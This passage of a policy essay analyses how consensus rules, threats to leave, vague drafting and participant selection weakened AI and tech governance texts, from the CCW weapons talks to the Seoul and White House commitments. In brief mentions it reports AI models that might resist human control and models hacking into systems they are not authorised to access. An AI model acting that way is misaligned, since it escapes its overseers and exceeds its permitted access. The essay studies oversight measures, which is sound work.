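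The conference adopted the result shortly before 5:00 on 21 November. The experts have two years to draw up the text, and its legal force is still undecided. The majority got a shorter timetable than the US had wanted, but the experts must again work by consensus, so any party can block the text.

Reports differ on who was responsible. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to US and Russian opposition. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, focuses on Russia. The difference matters less than it may seem, because the conference could not have adopted the word "negotiate" while Russia refused it, even with US support.

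#### Was a treaty available?

The consensus rule very probably prevented the majority from getting a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, an overwhelming majority at the conference wanted one, and more than 100 states had been pushing for a new law. They would probably have won even a vote that required a two-thirds majority. Few cases in this field show so clearly what participants would have adopted without a veto.

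Russia and the US have also resisted rules on military AI where they had no veto, so removing the veto might not produce a treaty that binds them. Both voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject, joined only by Burundi, Israel and North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. At a summit on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a voluntary declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The US and China did not, although any country could sign without waiting for the others.

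If the majority had outvoted Russia, it would probably have got a stronger text, but without two of the most important military powers. The majority can still try this, since the General Assembly does not need consensus and governments have negotiated treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. In 2025 most states still preferred to stay in the CCW, according to Bruun and colleagues, but Løvold now thinks governments serious about rules will have to go elsewhere.

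### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Between 2022 and 2024 it negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the US, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part.

The US could not veto the convention. It is only an observer at the Council of Europe and has no vote in the Committee of Ministers, which can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. But many European governments wanted the convention to have worldwide reach, and it would have looked less global if the US, home to most leading AI companies, had refused to sign.

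The main dispute was over whether the obligations should apply to private companies. An early draft covered AI systems designed, developed or used by public authorities or private actors. The US wanted the obligations to cover the public sector, with each country free to decide whether to extend them to companies. The UK and several non-European governments reportedly supported some version of this. The EU was about to regulate companies through its own AI Act and had little reason to exempt them.

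The compromise is in Article 3. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose. It may do this by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice in a declaration, which it can later amend.

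The negotiators removed a common set of obligations for companies but did not exempt them, though critics sometimes suggest they did. Two countries can both comply while one imposes binding duties on its AI developers and the other relies mainly on guidance. Since each party describes its own measures, an outsider would have difficulty proving that they were not "appropriate".

Civil society groups had little chance to see how this happened. In January 2023 the negotiating committee moved the drafting to a group open only to potential parties (governments and the EU). Press reports attributed the change to the US, which did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Civil society observers could still attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but they were excluded when governments negotiated the wording.

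There is little evidence that this exclusion caused the weaker coverage of companies. The US already opposed mandatory coverage, and observers would have had no vote in the drafting group, though their presence might have made it more embarrassing for governments to give way. The exclusion more clearly damaged the public record, because readers of the final text cannot tell which governments held out and which conceded early.

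The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention in May 2024. It opened for signature in September, and the US, the UK, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. A country that signs must also ratify the convention to become a party. The convention comes into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it was not yet in force, and the US had not ratified it.

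A stronger agreement was probably possible here, at least among Europeans. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention covers both the public and private sectors, and more than fifty countries have joined it, though the US has not. A similar AI convention would have needed only the governments willing to accept it.

It is less clear how much uniform coverage of companies would have added. EU members were going to regulate companies under the AI Act anyway, so the gain would have come mostly from European countries outside the EU, and one of those, the UK, was among the governments asking for flexibility. The negotiators gave up uniform coverage in the hope that the US would take part, and if it never ratifies, they will have gained only its signature.

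### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, set up a working group in 2011 to standardise a signal called Do Not Track. When a user turned it on, the browser attached a short message, "DNT: 1", to each request it sent to a website or an advertising company. The signal worked only if the company that received it chose to comply, because the message itself did not block anything.

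The group included browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy advocates. It worked by consensus, but no member had a formal veto, because W3C chairs can settle a question while some members still disagree. On difficult points, the chairs of this group collected written objections to each option and chose the option with the weakest objections.

At first an agreement seemed likely. US regulators had called for a Do Not Track system, and members of Congress had proposed laws. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the main American advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would respect a browser setting of this kind.

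Participants meant different things by "tracking". Privacy advocates wanted a company that received the signal to stop collecting data about a person's browsing across websites, with narrow exceptions such as security and billing. The industry was more willing to stop using the data to choose advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting it for other purposes, such as market research and product development. Under the industry's approach, a user who switched on the signal might see different advertisements while companies still recorded much of the same browsing.

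In mid-2012, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers had expected only a minority of users to find the setting and switch it on. The proposed standard's purpose had not changed, but complying with it could now mean losing data on a large share of the public. The Alliance argued that a default did not express a user's choice, and said it would not require its members to honour such signals.

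In July 2013 the chairs rejected an industry proposal as the basis for further drafting. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the group's best-known privacy advocates, resigned at the end of that month because he saw no prospect of agreement, and the group lost a strong critic. The Alliance withdrew in September, saying it would start its own process, and the group lost many of the companies that would have had to obey the signal.

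The remaining members kept working and agreed to define tracking as collecting data about a user's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where it arose. Websites under common control count as one context, so a large company could still follow a user across its own services. Otherwise the definition is fairly close to what the privacy advocates had asked for, because it covers collecting data as well as using it in advertising.

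Few companies implemented it. In January 2019 the W3C closed the group and published its specifications as notes, which are not standards. The group cited insufficient deployment and saw no sign that browsers or advertising companies planned to support the system more widely.

The argument that no strong agreement was possible is most convincing in this case. A majority vote in 2012 could have produced a strict definition sooner, but the advertisers could have ignored it. The group in effect tried this after the Alliance left. It adopted a stricter text than the industry wanted, and hardly anyone used it.

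A law could still have made advertisers respect such a signal. California later required businesses covered by its privacy law to treat a similar browser signal, the Global Privacy Control, as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the state's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly because Sephora had ignored the signal. The Californian rule concerns the sale and sharing of data, so it is narrower than some of what the Do Not Track group discussed. But companies had to obey it, and no decision rule at the W3C could have forced them to comply.

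### How a veto differs from a threat to leave

A member's veto is just as powerful if the others don't value its participation, but its threat to leave is only as strong as their wish to keep it. The CCW's other parties could not adopt a negotiating mandate without Russia's agreement, even if they would have been happy to negotiate without it. The US had considerable influence over the AI convention because the other negotiators wanted to keep it involved. Advertisers had even more influence over Do Not Track because the standard consisted almost entirely of instructions to them.

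When a member threatens to leave, the others can also refuse to give in, as the W3C group did, and find out how useful the text is without that member. They cannot get past a veto in the same forum, so the majority has to start again elsewhere. Russia could then refuse to sign the text but could not block it. The power to block and the power to leave are therefore closer in practice than the formal rules suggest. If governments move the autonomous weapons talks to the General Assembly, they will have to decide how much wording to give up for a reluctant signature, as the Council of Europe did with the US.

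A member that walks out usually loses its influence over the text. The advertisers could accept this loss because the finished standard would be voluntary. They would have had a much stronger reason to stay if a regulator had planned to enforce whatever the group adopted. A government that leaves treaty talks is in a similar position, because a treaty generally binds only the countries that join it.

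A concession to a member that may leave is also riskier than it looks, because negotiators weaken the text immediately while the member can delay its final commitment for years, as the US has done with the AI convention. The Digital Advertising Alliance made its White House promise in 2012 and had left the group by the following autumn. It would be safer to make the weaker terms conditional, for example by letting a lighter rule lapse if the member that asked for it has not ratified by a fixed date. The member might refuse this condition, but the others would then learn, before conceding anything, that its signature was unlikely to lead to ratification.

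## How vague wording produces agreement

Negotiators who can't outvote a reluctant member but want to keep it in the group can write a sentence that each side reads differently. A company that wants light testing and a campaign group that wants heavy testing can both sign a promise of "appropriate" testing, and each can believe it got what it wanted.

How much vague wording weakens a commitment depends on who interprets it later. In the earlier example of five members, A to E, the existing rule is a 1 on a scale of 10, A would like a 2, and A's veto prevents any text stricter than a 3. Suppose the drafters replace the number with the word "appropriate", and a regulator will later decide whether that means a 2 or a 6. A 6 is four points from what A wants, while having no agreement leaves the rule at 1, which is one point away. A will sign if it thinks the chance of a 6 is no more than one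 in four. At exactly one in four, the average level of testing is 3, the same as under the strictest precise text A would accept.

So vague wording doesn't raise the average if everyone agrees about the odds, but it does if A is too optimistic. If A thinks the chance of a 6 is one in ten when it is really one in two, A will sign and the average rises to 4. Campaigners can make the opposite mistake and give up on a law because they wrongly expect the wording to be read strictly.

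Many AI agreements have no regulator or court to interpret them, so each member applies its own reading. A tests at 2 and E, the most eager member, tests at 9, as both could have done without an agreement.

### Clauses that opponents can both sign

In May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, where governments signed separate declarations. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. It has an example of each of the common drafting techniques:

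- A qualifier lets the company decide when a duty applies. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". A company that never assesses a model during training can argue that it wasn't appropriate.
- "Should" replaces "shall". In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The Seoul drafters used "will" for the main commitments but switched to "should" for many of the details. Risk assessments, for instance, "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", which adds a qualifier as well.
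- A duty to have a process replaces a limit. Companies must set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model turns out to be too risky. A company can meet this duty by publishing a procedure, whether or not the procedure would stop anything.
- Each signatory sets its own threshold. Companies must name the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, but the commitments contain no common figure or test.
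- A key term has no definition. The whole exercise concerns "severe" risks. The drafters defined "frontier AI" and even "home governments", but not "severe".

There can be good reasons for vague wording. Nobody in 2024 had a reliable way to measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a fixed number might have been wrong within a year. The drafters cited "the evolving state of the science". But the same wording suits a company that wants to avoid a firm commitment, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart by reading the clause.

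### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

| Question | Answer in the commitments |
|---|---|
| Who sets the risk threshold? | The company, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed it? | The company |
| What follows if it has? | The company follows its own process, and in the extreme case does not develop or deploy the model |
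| Who checks all this? | Nobody in particular |

Commitment IV comes closest to a hard limit. Each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below its thresholds. This promise is stronger than anything in many later pledges, but the company sets the thresholds and assesses the risks itself.

Suppose two companies train nearly identical models, each able to give a novice substantial help with making a dangerous pathogen. Company X has defined that level of help as intolerable, so it must add safeguards or withhold its model. Company Y has set its threshold at help that makes a mass-casualty attack likely, and it judges that its model is below that threshold, so it can release the model. Both companies have kept their commitments, although the two models pose much the same danger to the public.

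Companies could also change their thresholds, since they said that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly. The thresholds should align with international agreements that a company's home government has joined, but those agreements differ between signatories, which include Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

The definition of frontier AI creates another gap, because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a literal reading, a company slightly behind the leaders has no frontier models, so none of the commitments apply to it.

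The companies promised to publish how they implement the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself what is disproportionate. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks, which a company can do by admitting that they play no part. Critics could quote that admission against the company, though, because the companies also affirmed a general commitment to external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

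A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it is to prove a breach. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released the model in March but had not published details of its safety testing until weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The complaint was reasonable, since a safety report is most useful before the public starts using a model. But Google's reply was also reasonable, because the commitments set no deadline for such reports.

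### What the companies published

The most precise promise in the Seoul text was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI had only a draft at the deadline. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. The remaining original signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were missing from the count and faced no penalty.

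Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise required little new work from them. The other seven published theirs afterwards, most in February 2025. The timing suggests that the deadline led some companies to publish sooner, and perhaps led others to publish when they otherwise wouldn't have. The precise duty with a deadline probably influenced behaviour more than the vaguer clauses did, though it was also easier to meet.

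Several frameworks have changed since then:

- In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.
- In September 2025, Google DeepMind added risks from harmful manipulation to its framework and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control.
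- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that pausing alone would leave less careful developers setting the pace.

Google's change widened the list of risks, while OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened a limit. All three companies gave public reasons, as the Seoul text requires. Anthropic's change is the hardest to reconcile with commitment IV, a promise to stop with no exception for what rivals are doing. Anthropic could reply that it still sets its own thresholds and judges whether its mitigations are good enough. The drafters allowed "approaches" to evolve but did not explain whether a company may therefore drop the promise to stop, and no institution is responsible for deciding.

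OpenAI and Anthropic both cited worries about competitors that had not accepted the same restraint. A common threshold would have partly solved this problem because each company would have known where the others had to stop. Letting each company set its own threshold made the Seoul text easier to sign, but also gave every signatory a reason to loosen its limit later.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

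The Joint Commitment that six developers made at the White House in September 2026 includes third-party evaluation as one of its main parts. The Seoul companies had affirmed external red-teaming only as one of several best practices, without saying who would do it or how often. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg described internal risk reviews, external auditors and possibly several layers of auditing after the meeting. But the published accounts of the Joint Commitment mention no risk threshold and no promise to stop developing a model.

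Under its internal terms, as Duball reports them, companies should adopt controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and give oversight staff enough power to prevent the models from hacking into systems they aren't authorized to access. These are duties to have a process, so a company that monitored a model, found that it behaved badly and released it anyway would still have met the duty to monitor.

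An independent board-level committee is supposed to review internal progress reports on these controls. It may be less independent than it appears, because it depends on reports written by the company's own staff. A strong committee would need the power to question engineers directly, commission its own tests or delay a release. The reported terms include none of these powers, although a company could grant them voluntarily.

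President Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". No reported term gives one signatory the right to examine another, though the arrangement would be a serious check if, for example, Google could inspect OpenAI's tests. House Speaker Mike Johnson more cautiously called the pledge a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations". Scribner and colleagues noted on the day that its scope and enforcement were unclear because the full details had not come out. By then, the chief executives were already praising the agreement publicly.

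### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten principles from King Charles's meeting with AI leaders are vaguer still, partly because of their grammar. Of the ten headings listed in the New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), five have "AI" as their subject. The others have abstract subjects, as in "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". None has a developer or a government as its subject. A heading such as "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" describes how a technology ought to be without identifying who has broken the principle if it isn't.

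"Must" appears in only two headings. One is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", and reports already interpret it differently. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as a requirement that humans always control the technology. Accountability is different from control, because a company could name an executive to answer for a system's mistakes while letting the system run with nobody able to intervene in time. Someone who fears a loss of control and someone who mainly wants clear legal responsibility can both be happy with the heading.

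The full document is more specific. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), relying on Politico, reports that each principle comes with "practical implications". One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. An outsider could check fairly easily whether people have that option. But hospitals, courts and schools usually make those decisions, so much of the burden would fall on the organisations that use AI rather than on the developers that helped write the principles.

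The principles also call on developers to address "potential existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival. The word "potential" lets people who doubt that such risks exist accept the wording. Even so, campaigners can now cite a text that Nvidia and Microsoft staff worked on and that treats the subject as a proper concern for developers.

It isn't clear that any company signed. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* repeats an AI Weekly report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". KBY is a weak source, but the Ditchley Foundation's announcement is consistent with it. The foundation lists the companies among those whose staff contributed but doesn't call them signatories, and it quotes OpenAI's George Osborne as saying that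 the company welcomes the principles, which isn't a promise to follow them.

Ditchley describes the principles as values and limits against which people "might judge our choices", and never claimed to be writing rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed them but argued that companies cannot go on as if they alone decide what happens. Thesis9 suggests that the main benefit will come later, when journalists or regulators can compare a company's conduct with the words it endorsed. That comparison would work better for the right to a human appeal than for prudence, since nearly every company believes it is being prudent.

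### "Red lines" in Brussels

Critics usually have to infer from the finished text that someone wanted firmer wording, but in one European case a participant described how it disappeared. In 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked on a list of "red lines" with Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando. The list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control.

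Metzinger gave his account in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, when the guidelines came out. He said the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a "positive vision" of AI, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". According to Metzinger, three of the lines were cut and the rest were softened to "critical concerns". He called the guidelines deliberately vague, but also thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

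The group's own documents are drier but compatible with his account. In the draft it published in December 2018, the relevant section was already about "critical concerns", so someone comparing only the published versions would miss the change. The group said in the draft that its members had not agreed on how far the listed practices raised concerns, and it asked the public for comments. In the final guidelines, the members said they supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every statement.

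They also wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other interests, so they could argue that they had kept a firm limit. But a company can easily tell whether it is selling a citizen-scoring system to a government. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a product violates human dignity, and its lawyers would probably conclude that it doesn't.

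Metzinger is a witness with a strong opinion. The group's documents confirm that members disagreed, but they don't show who pressed for which words. His account also leaves some doubt about whether the need for consensus was to blame, because if "many" members wanted the red lines gone, including some from outside industry, they might also have won a vote.

### The defence of vagueness

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has given the best-known argument for leaving disagreements unresolved. In a 1995 *Harvard Law Review* article, he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Some people want to protect endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, while others hope that an obscure plant will contain a useful medicine. Both groups can support the same law, but they might never pass it if they had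 to settle their philosophical differences first.

Sunstein thought such agreements save time and let people with very different convictions live under common rules. In his view, the losers in a dispute lose only that particular decision and don't have to accept that their deepest beliefs are wrong. People can also change their minds later without abandoning a grand theory.

In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a similar argument about AI policy. They proposed that researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about future, more powerful systems work together on policies both groups could support, without having to decide whose worry mattered more.

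However, this argument supports vague reasons more than vague duties. Suppose developers, ministries and campaigners agree that before any new model is released, an outside laboratory must test whether it can help with biological weapons. One may fear human extinction, another lawsuits, and a third may want the public to trust AI. Their agreement is incompletely theorized in Sunstein's sense, yet everyone can tell whether a company has complied.

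Participants in the AI texts often do the opposite, agreeing on a general idea such as safety or accountability and leaving the particular duties open. Sunstein discussed this kind of agreement too. Constitutions often rely on it, because people can endorse freedom of speech in general while disagreeing about which speech it protects. He saw that such wording can give a society stability and room to adapt, but can also hide serious disagreement about actual cases. Courts usually settle those cases under a constitution, while the Seoul commitments mostly leave them to the companies.

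Defenders of vague wording can still argue that it gets people to take part and that the wording can be made more precise later. A company that has publicly accepted a principle may find it awkward to reject a reasonable specification of it. This is a prediction, so evidence can count for or against it.

### Whether the wording became more precise

The Joint Commitment provides some early support. It now sets deadlines of the end of December for safety teams and outside evaluators, and the end of January for internal controls and compliance committees. A company that has no safety team in January will have missed the deadline, even if it says it is working on one.

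But the reported terms set deadlines without specifying how many people a safety team needs, which models an evaluator may examine or what happens after a bad result. A company could meet the December deadline with a very small team and a contract that lets evaluators see a model for one afternoon before release. The same companies also had to agree to the deadlines, so there is no reason to expect details that the least willing of them would have refused. None of the deadlines had passed by early December 2026, and what the companies have set up by February will be more useful evidence.

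In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from companies on subjects such as testing, model security and labels for AI-generated content. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

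Lawyers noticed the loose wording at once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) said the companies agreed only "generally" to several research aims, including protecting children and privacy. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out that the companies would have tested their models before release anyway, and that the testing commitment lacked detail about what the tests would involve or who would run them.

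One change in the wording did make the commitments more demanding for some companies. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company with weaker models could keep releasing new ones untested as long as none was more powerful than the leading models. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), instead compared new models with the most advanced model of the company making the promise. A smaller developer's next big model would therefore be covered even if it was much less powerful than GPT-4. Thresholds that vary between companies can thus be the stronger choice, at least when the drafters set the formula and the company cannot pick its own number.

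Wang and co-authors published a study of how well the sixteen companies had kept these commitments in 2025. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators with concrete criteria and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average for this was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

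A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to invest in security, which they could do without telling anyone, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Since the scores depend on disclosure, they probably understate what companies did, particularly on this commitment. They could also overstate the effect of the pledge, because a company earns credit for things it would have done anyway. The study has no comparable group of companies that didn't sign, so it can't isolate the pledge's effect.

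Two years after the first companies signed, Wang and co-authors still had to write their own scoring criteria because the commitments contained none. A company with a poor score can correctly answer that it never agreed to those criteria. The administration had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it left office in January 2025. The companies had said the commitments would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and Congress has not passed a law that does. In this case, the process that produced the vague wording did not later make it precise, and the outsiders who wrote precise criteria had no power to hold the companies to them.

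Part of Metzinger's list later became law. In June 2019, two months after the ethics guidelines, the same expert group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated detrimental treatment, and companies have had to comply since February 2025. The vague guidelines may have helped by keeping the group together long enough to make its recommendation. But the ban became binding because legislators wrote it into law under rules that let them outvote opponents. The AI Act does not cover military systems, so it left out Metzinger's red line on autonomous weapons.

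## Who takes part in the drafting

The European Commission influenced its AI ethics guidelines by choosing the 52 experts who wrote them. Most multistakeholder processes begin with a similar choice. Who keeps attending then depends largely on money and patience. A large company can pay an employee to attend years of meetings, while a small charity may have one person covering the subject part-time. Critics who keep losing arguments have to decide whether to stay. Some participants can vote on the text and others can only comment. Somebody also has to pay the secretariat, the staff who organise the meetings and often prepare the drafts.

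### Seats for the people affected

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviews 40 international initiatives in which companies and campaign groups, sometimes with governments, set standards that affect human rights. About two-thirds of them cover farming, forestry, fishing, mining or energy. Only one, the Global Network Initiative, is specific to technology. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, based the report on ten years of work, including interviews with hundreds of people and more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' procedures and policies.

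Of the multistakeholder initiatives that disclose who sits on their main decision-making body, 98% include both industry and civil society. Only 13% include the people whose lives the standards affect, such as farm workers or communities near mines, and none gives them a majority. Campaign groups often stand in for them, but many of these groups are short of money and technical staff. They also need majority or consensus support for any major reform, and the old rules continue until they get it. A company that dislikes a reform can ask for more discussion while the campaigners use up their budgets. Critics also complain about who can afford to sit on JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards.

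Many of the resulting standards were weak. MSI Integrity examined eight prominent supply-chain initiatives and found that more than half mention or loosely encourage a living or fair wage, but only one requires companies to pay a living wage within a fixed time. It concluded that such initiatives are useful for learning and building trust, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights.

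The review is good evidence that these bodies rarely give affected people a vote. It is weaker evidence that the lack of a vote is why the standards are weak, because nearly all the initiatives have the same mix of companies and campaign groups, leaving little to compare. Bennett Freeman, who helped found or run four of the initiatives, replied in a blog series from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic that their founders only wanted a baseline that governments would later add to. But he conceded several of the criticisms about membership, including that the Fair Labor Association, which sets standards for clothing factories, had suffered from having no trade unions on its board.

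### The facial recognition talks

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write rules for the commercial use of facial recognition. NTIA's official record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, gives the original goal as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". No company would have to adopt the code, but regulators could act against one that publicly adopted it and then broke it. The record lists eight meetings in the first six months.

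Nine privacy and consumer advocates walked out in June 2015. In a joint statement published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), they said that in many contexts companies should get people's active consent before using facial recognition on them. The industry participants had not accepted this for any concrete scenario, and would not even agree that people should be able to walk down a public street without unfamiliar companies tracking them and identifying them by name.

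One of the nine, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law, said that most of the leading companies already turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in. CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* also reports his complaint that the trade associations had taken a less protective position than the companies they represented. If he is right, the associations were refusing to recommend a practice that many of their own members followed.

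This has at least two plausible explanations. A trade association has to keep all its members reasonably happy, so a single firm that wants to scan faces without asking permission may be able to soften the association's position before the talks start. The other companies may also have been willing to ask permission but not to promise that they always would. In either case, inviting associations instead of individual companies probably hid the more careful firms.

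The talks went on without the advocates. NetChoice, an e-commerce trade association, told AFP (2015) that consensus still looked possible on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing facial data with anyone who would not otherwise have it. A year and three meetings later, "a group of stakeholders" agreed on a text that covers almost exactly those subjects. It is no longer an enforceable code. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* offers "general guidelines" and leaves companies to decide how to apply them:

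- On consent, the text encourages companies to "consider" whether people enrol voluntarily or involuntarily. It doesn't recommend either.
- On sharing, it encourages companies that identify people to let them control whether an unaffiliated company gets their facial data, unless that company already has it.
- On data security, it is a little firmer, since companies "should" have reasonable safeguards.
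- Security uses are outside its scope. A shop that scans every customer's face to look for known shoplifters can ignore the whole document.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) also criticizes the recommendations for not encouraging companies to let people review, correct or delete their data. The recommendations only encourage companies that already offer this to explain how it works.

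The advocates who walked out probably wouldn't have won the consent rule by staying, since they had already tried for 16 months. They might have won smaller concessions, such as a line about deletion, but they would also have lent their names to a text that they thought gave people almost no protection. The Federation was instead able to cite the result as proof that the US needed a privacy law. The industry side was happier, and a representative of the Interactive Advertising Bureau told Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* that the talks had left it better informed about consumers' expectations. The main consumer groups had been absent for the last year of those talks.

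In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (Grant, 2015), Susan Grant of the Federation complained that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business. In *When the Default Is No Penalty* (Kaminski, 2016), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski analysed the talks using the idea of a penalty default, a rule that applies if negotiators fail to agree and is unpleasant enough to make them settle. Most states had no such rule, so a company that refused every proposal could carry on as before.

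Illinois was an exception, because its law has required companies since 2008 to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces. Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law. A consent rule was therefore possible, but the advocates would have needed the support of legislators or judges, which more seats at the NTIA would not have given them.

### A majority of members and little influence

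Privacy groups were a minority in the facial recognition talks, but non-profits of various kinds made up more than half the members of the Partnership on AI when one of them resigned in October 2020. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, had set up the Partnership in 2016 to discuss AI's effects on society and develop good practices. By 2020 it had over 100 members, among them Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, according to VentureBeat (2020).

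Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership about a year before resigning, hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". Access Now said in its resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had seen no sign that membership changed companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society regularly. It also said that the members disagreed so much that the Partnership's publications were of little use to an organisation that wanted firm limits, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

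The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons told VentureBeat that companies had made some incremental changes, and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a competition to detect deepfakes. Lyons said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. The Partnership had taken no position on facial recognition because it decided case by case where it could do the most good.

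The request for patience was fair for such a young organisation, but the examples were less convincing, because a company can enter a deepfake competition without giving up anything it sells. The Partnership had firmly opposed using algorithms to help decide which defendants to hold before trial, but facial recognition was more awkward because Amazon and Microsoft were well-known vendors. VentureBeat also noted that the Partnership rarely reveals which members contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders can't easily check whether the companies kept it from taking a position on facial recognition.

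Access Now might have been disappointed in any case. It wanted a ban, and an organisation that includes both a technology's sellers and its strongest opponents is unlikely to recommend one by consensus. Several other members, including the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF, campaigned for bans in cities and legislatures while remaining in the Partnership. They seem to have used it to talk to companies and pressed their stronger demands elsewhere.

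The Partnership still brings companies together with universities and non-profits, and it mainly produces voluntary guidance. In 2023, for example, it published recommendations on AI-generated media and on releasing large general-purpose models safely.

### The Frontier Model Forum

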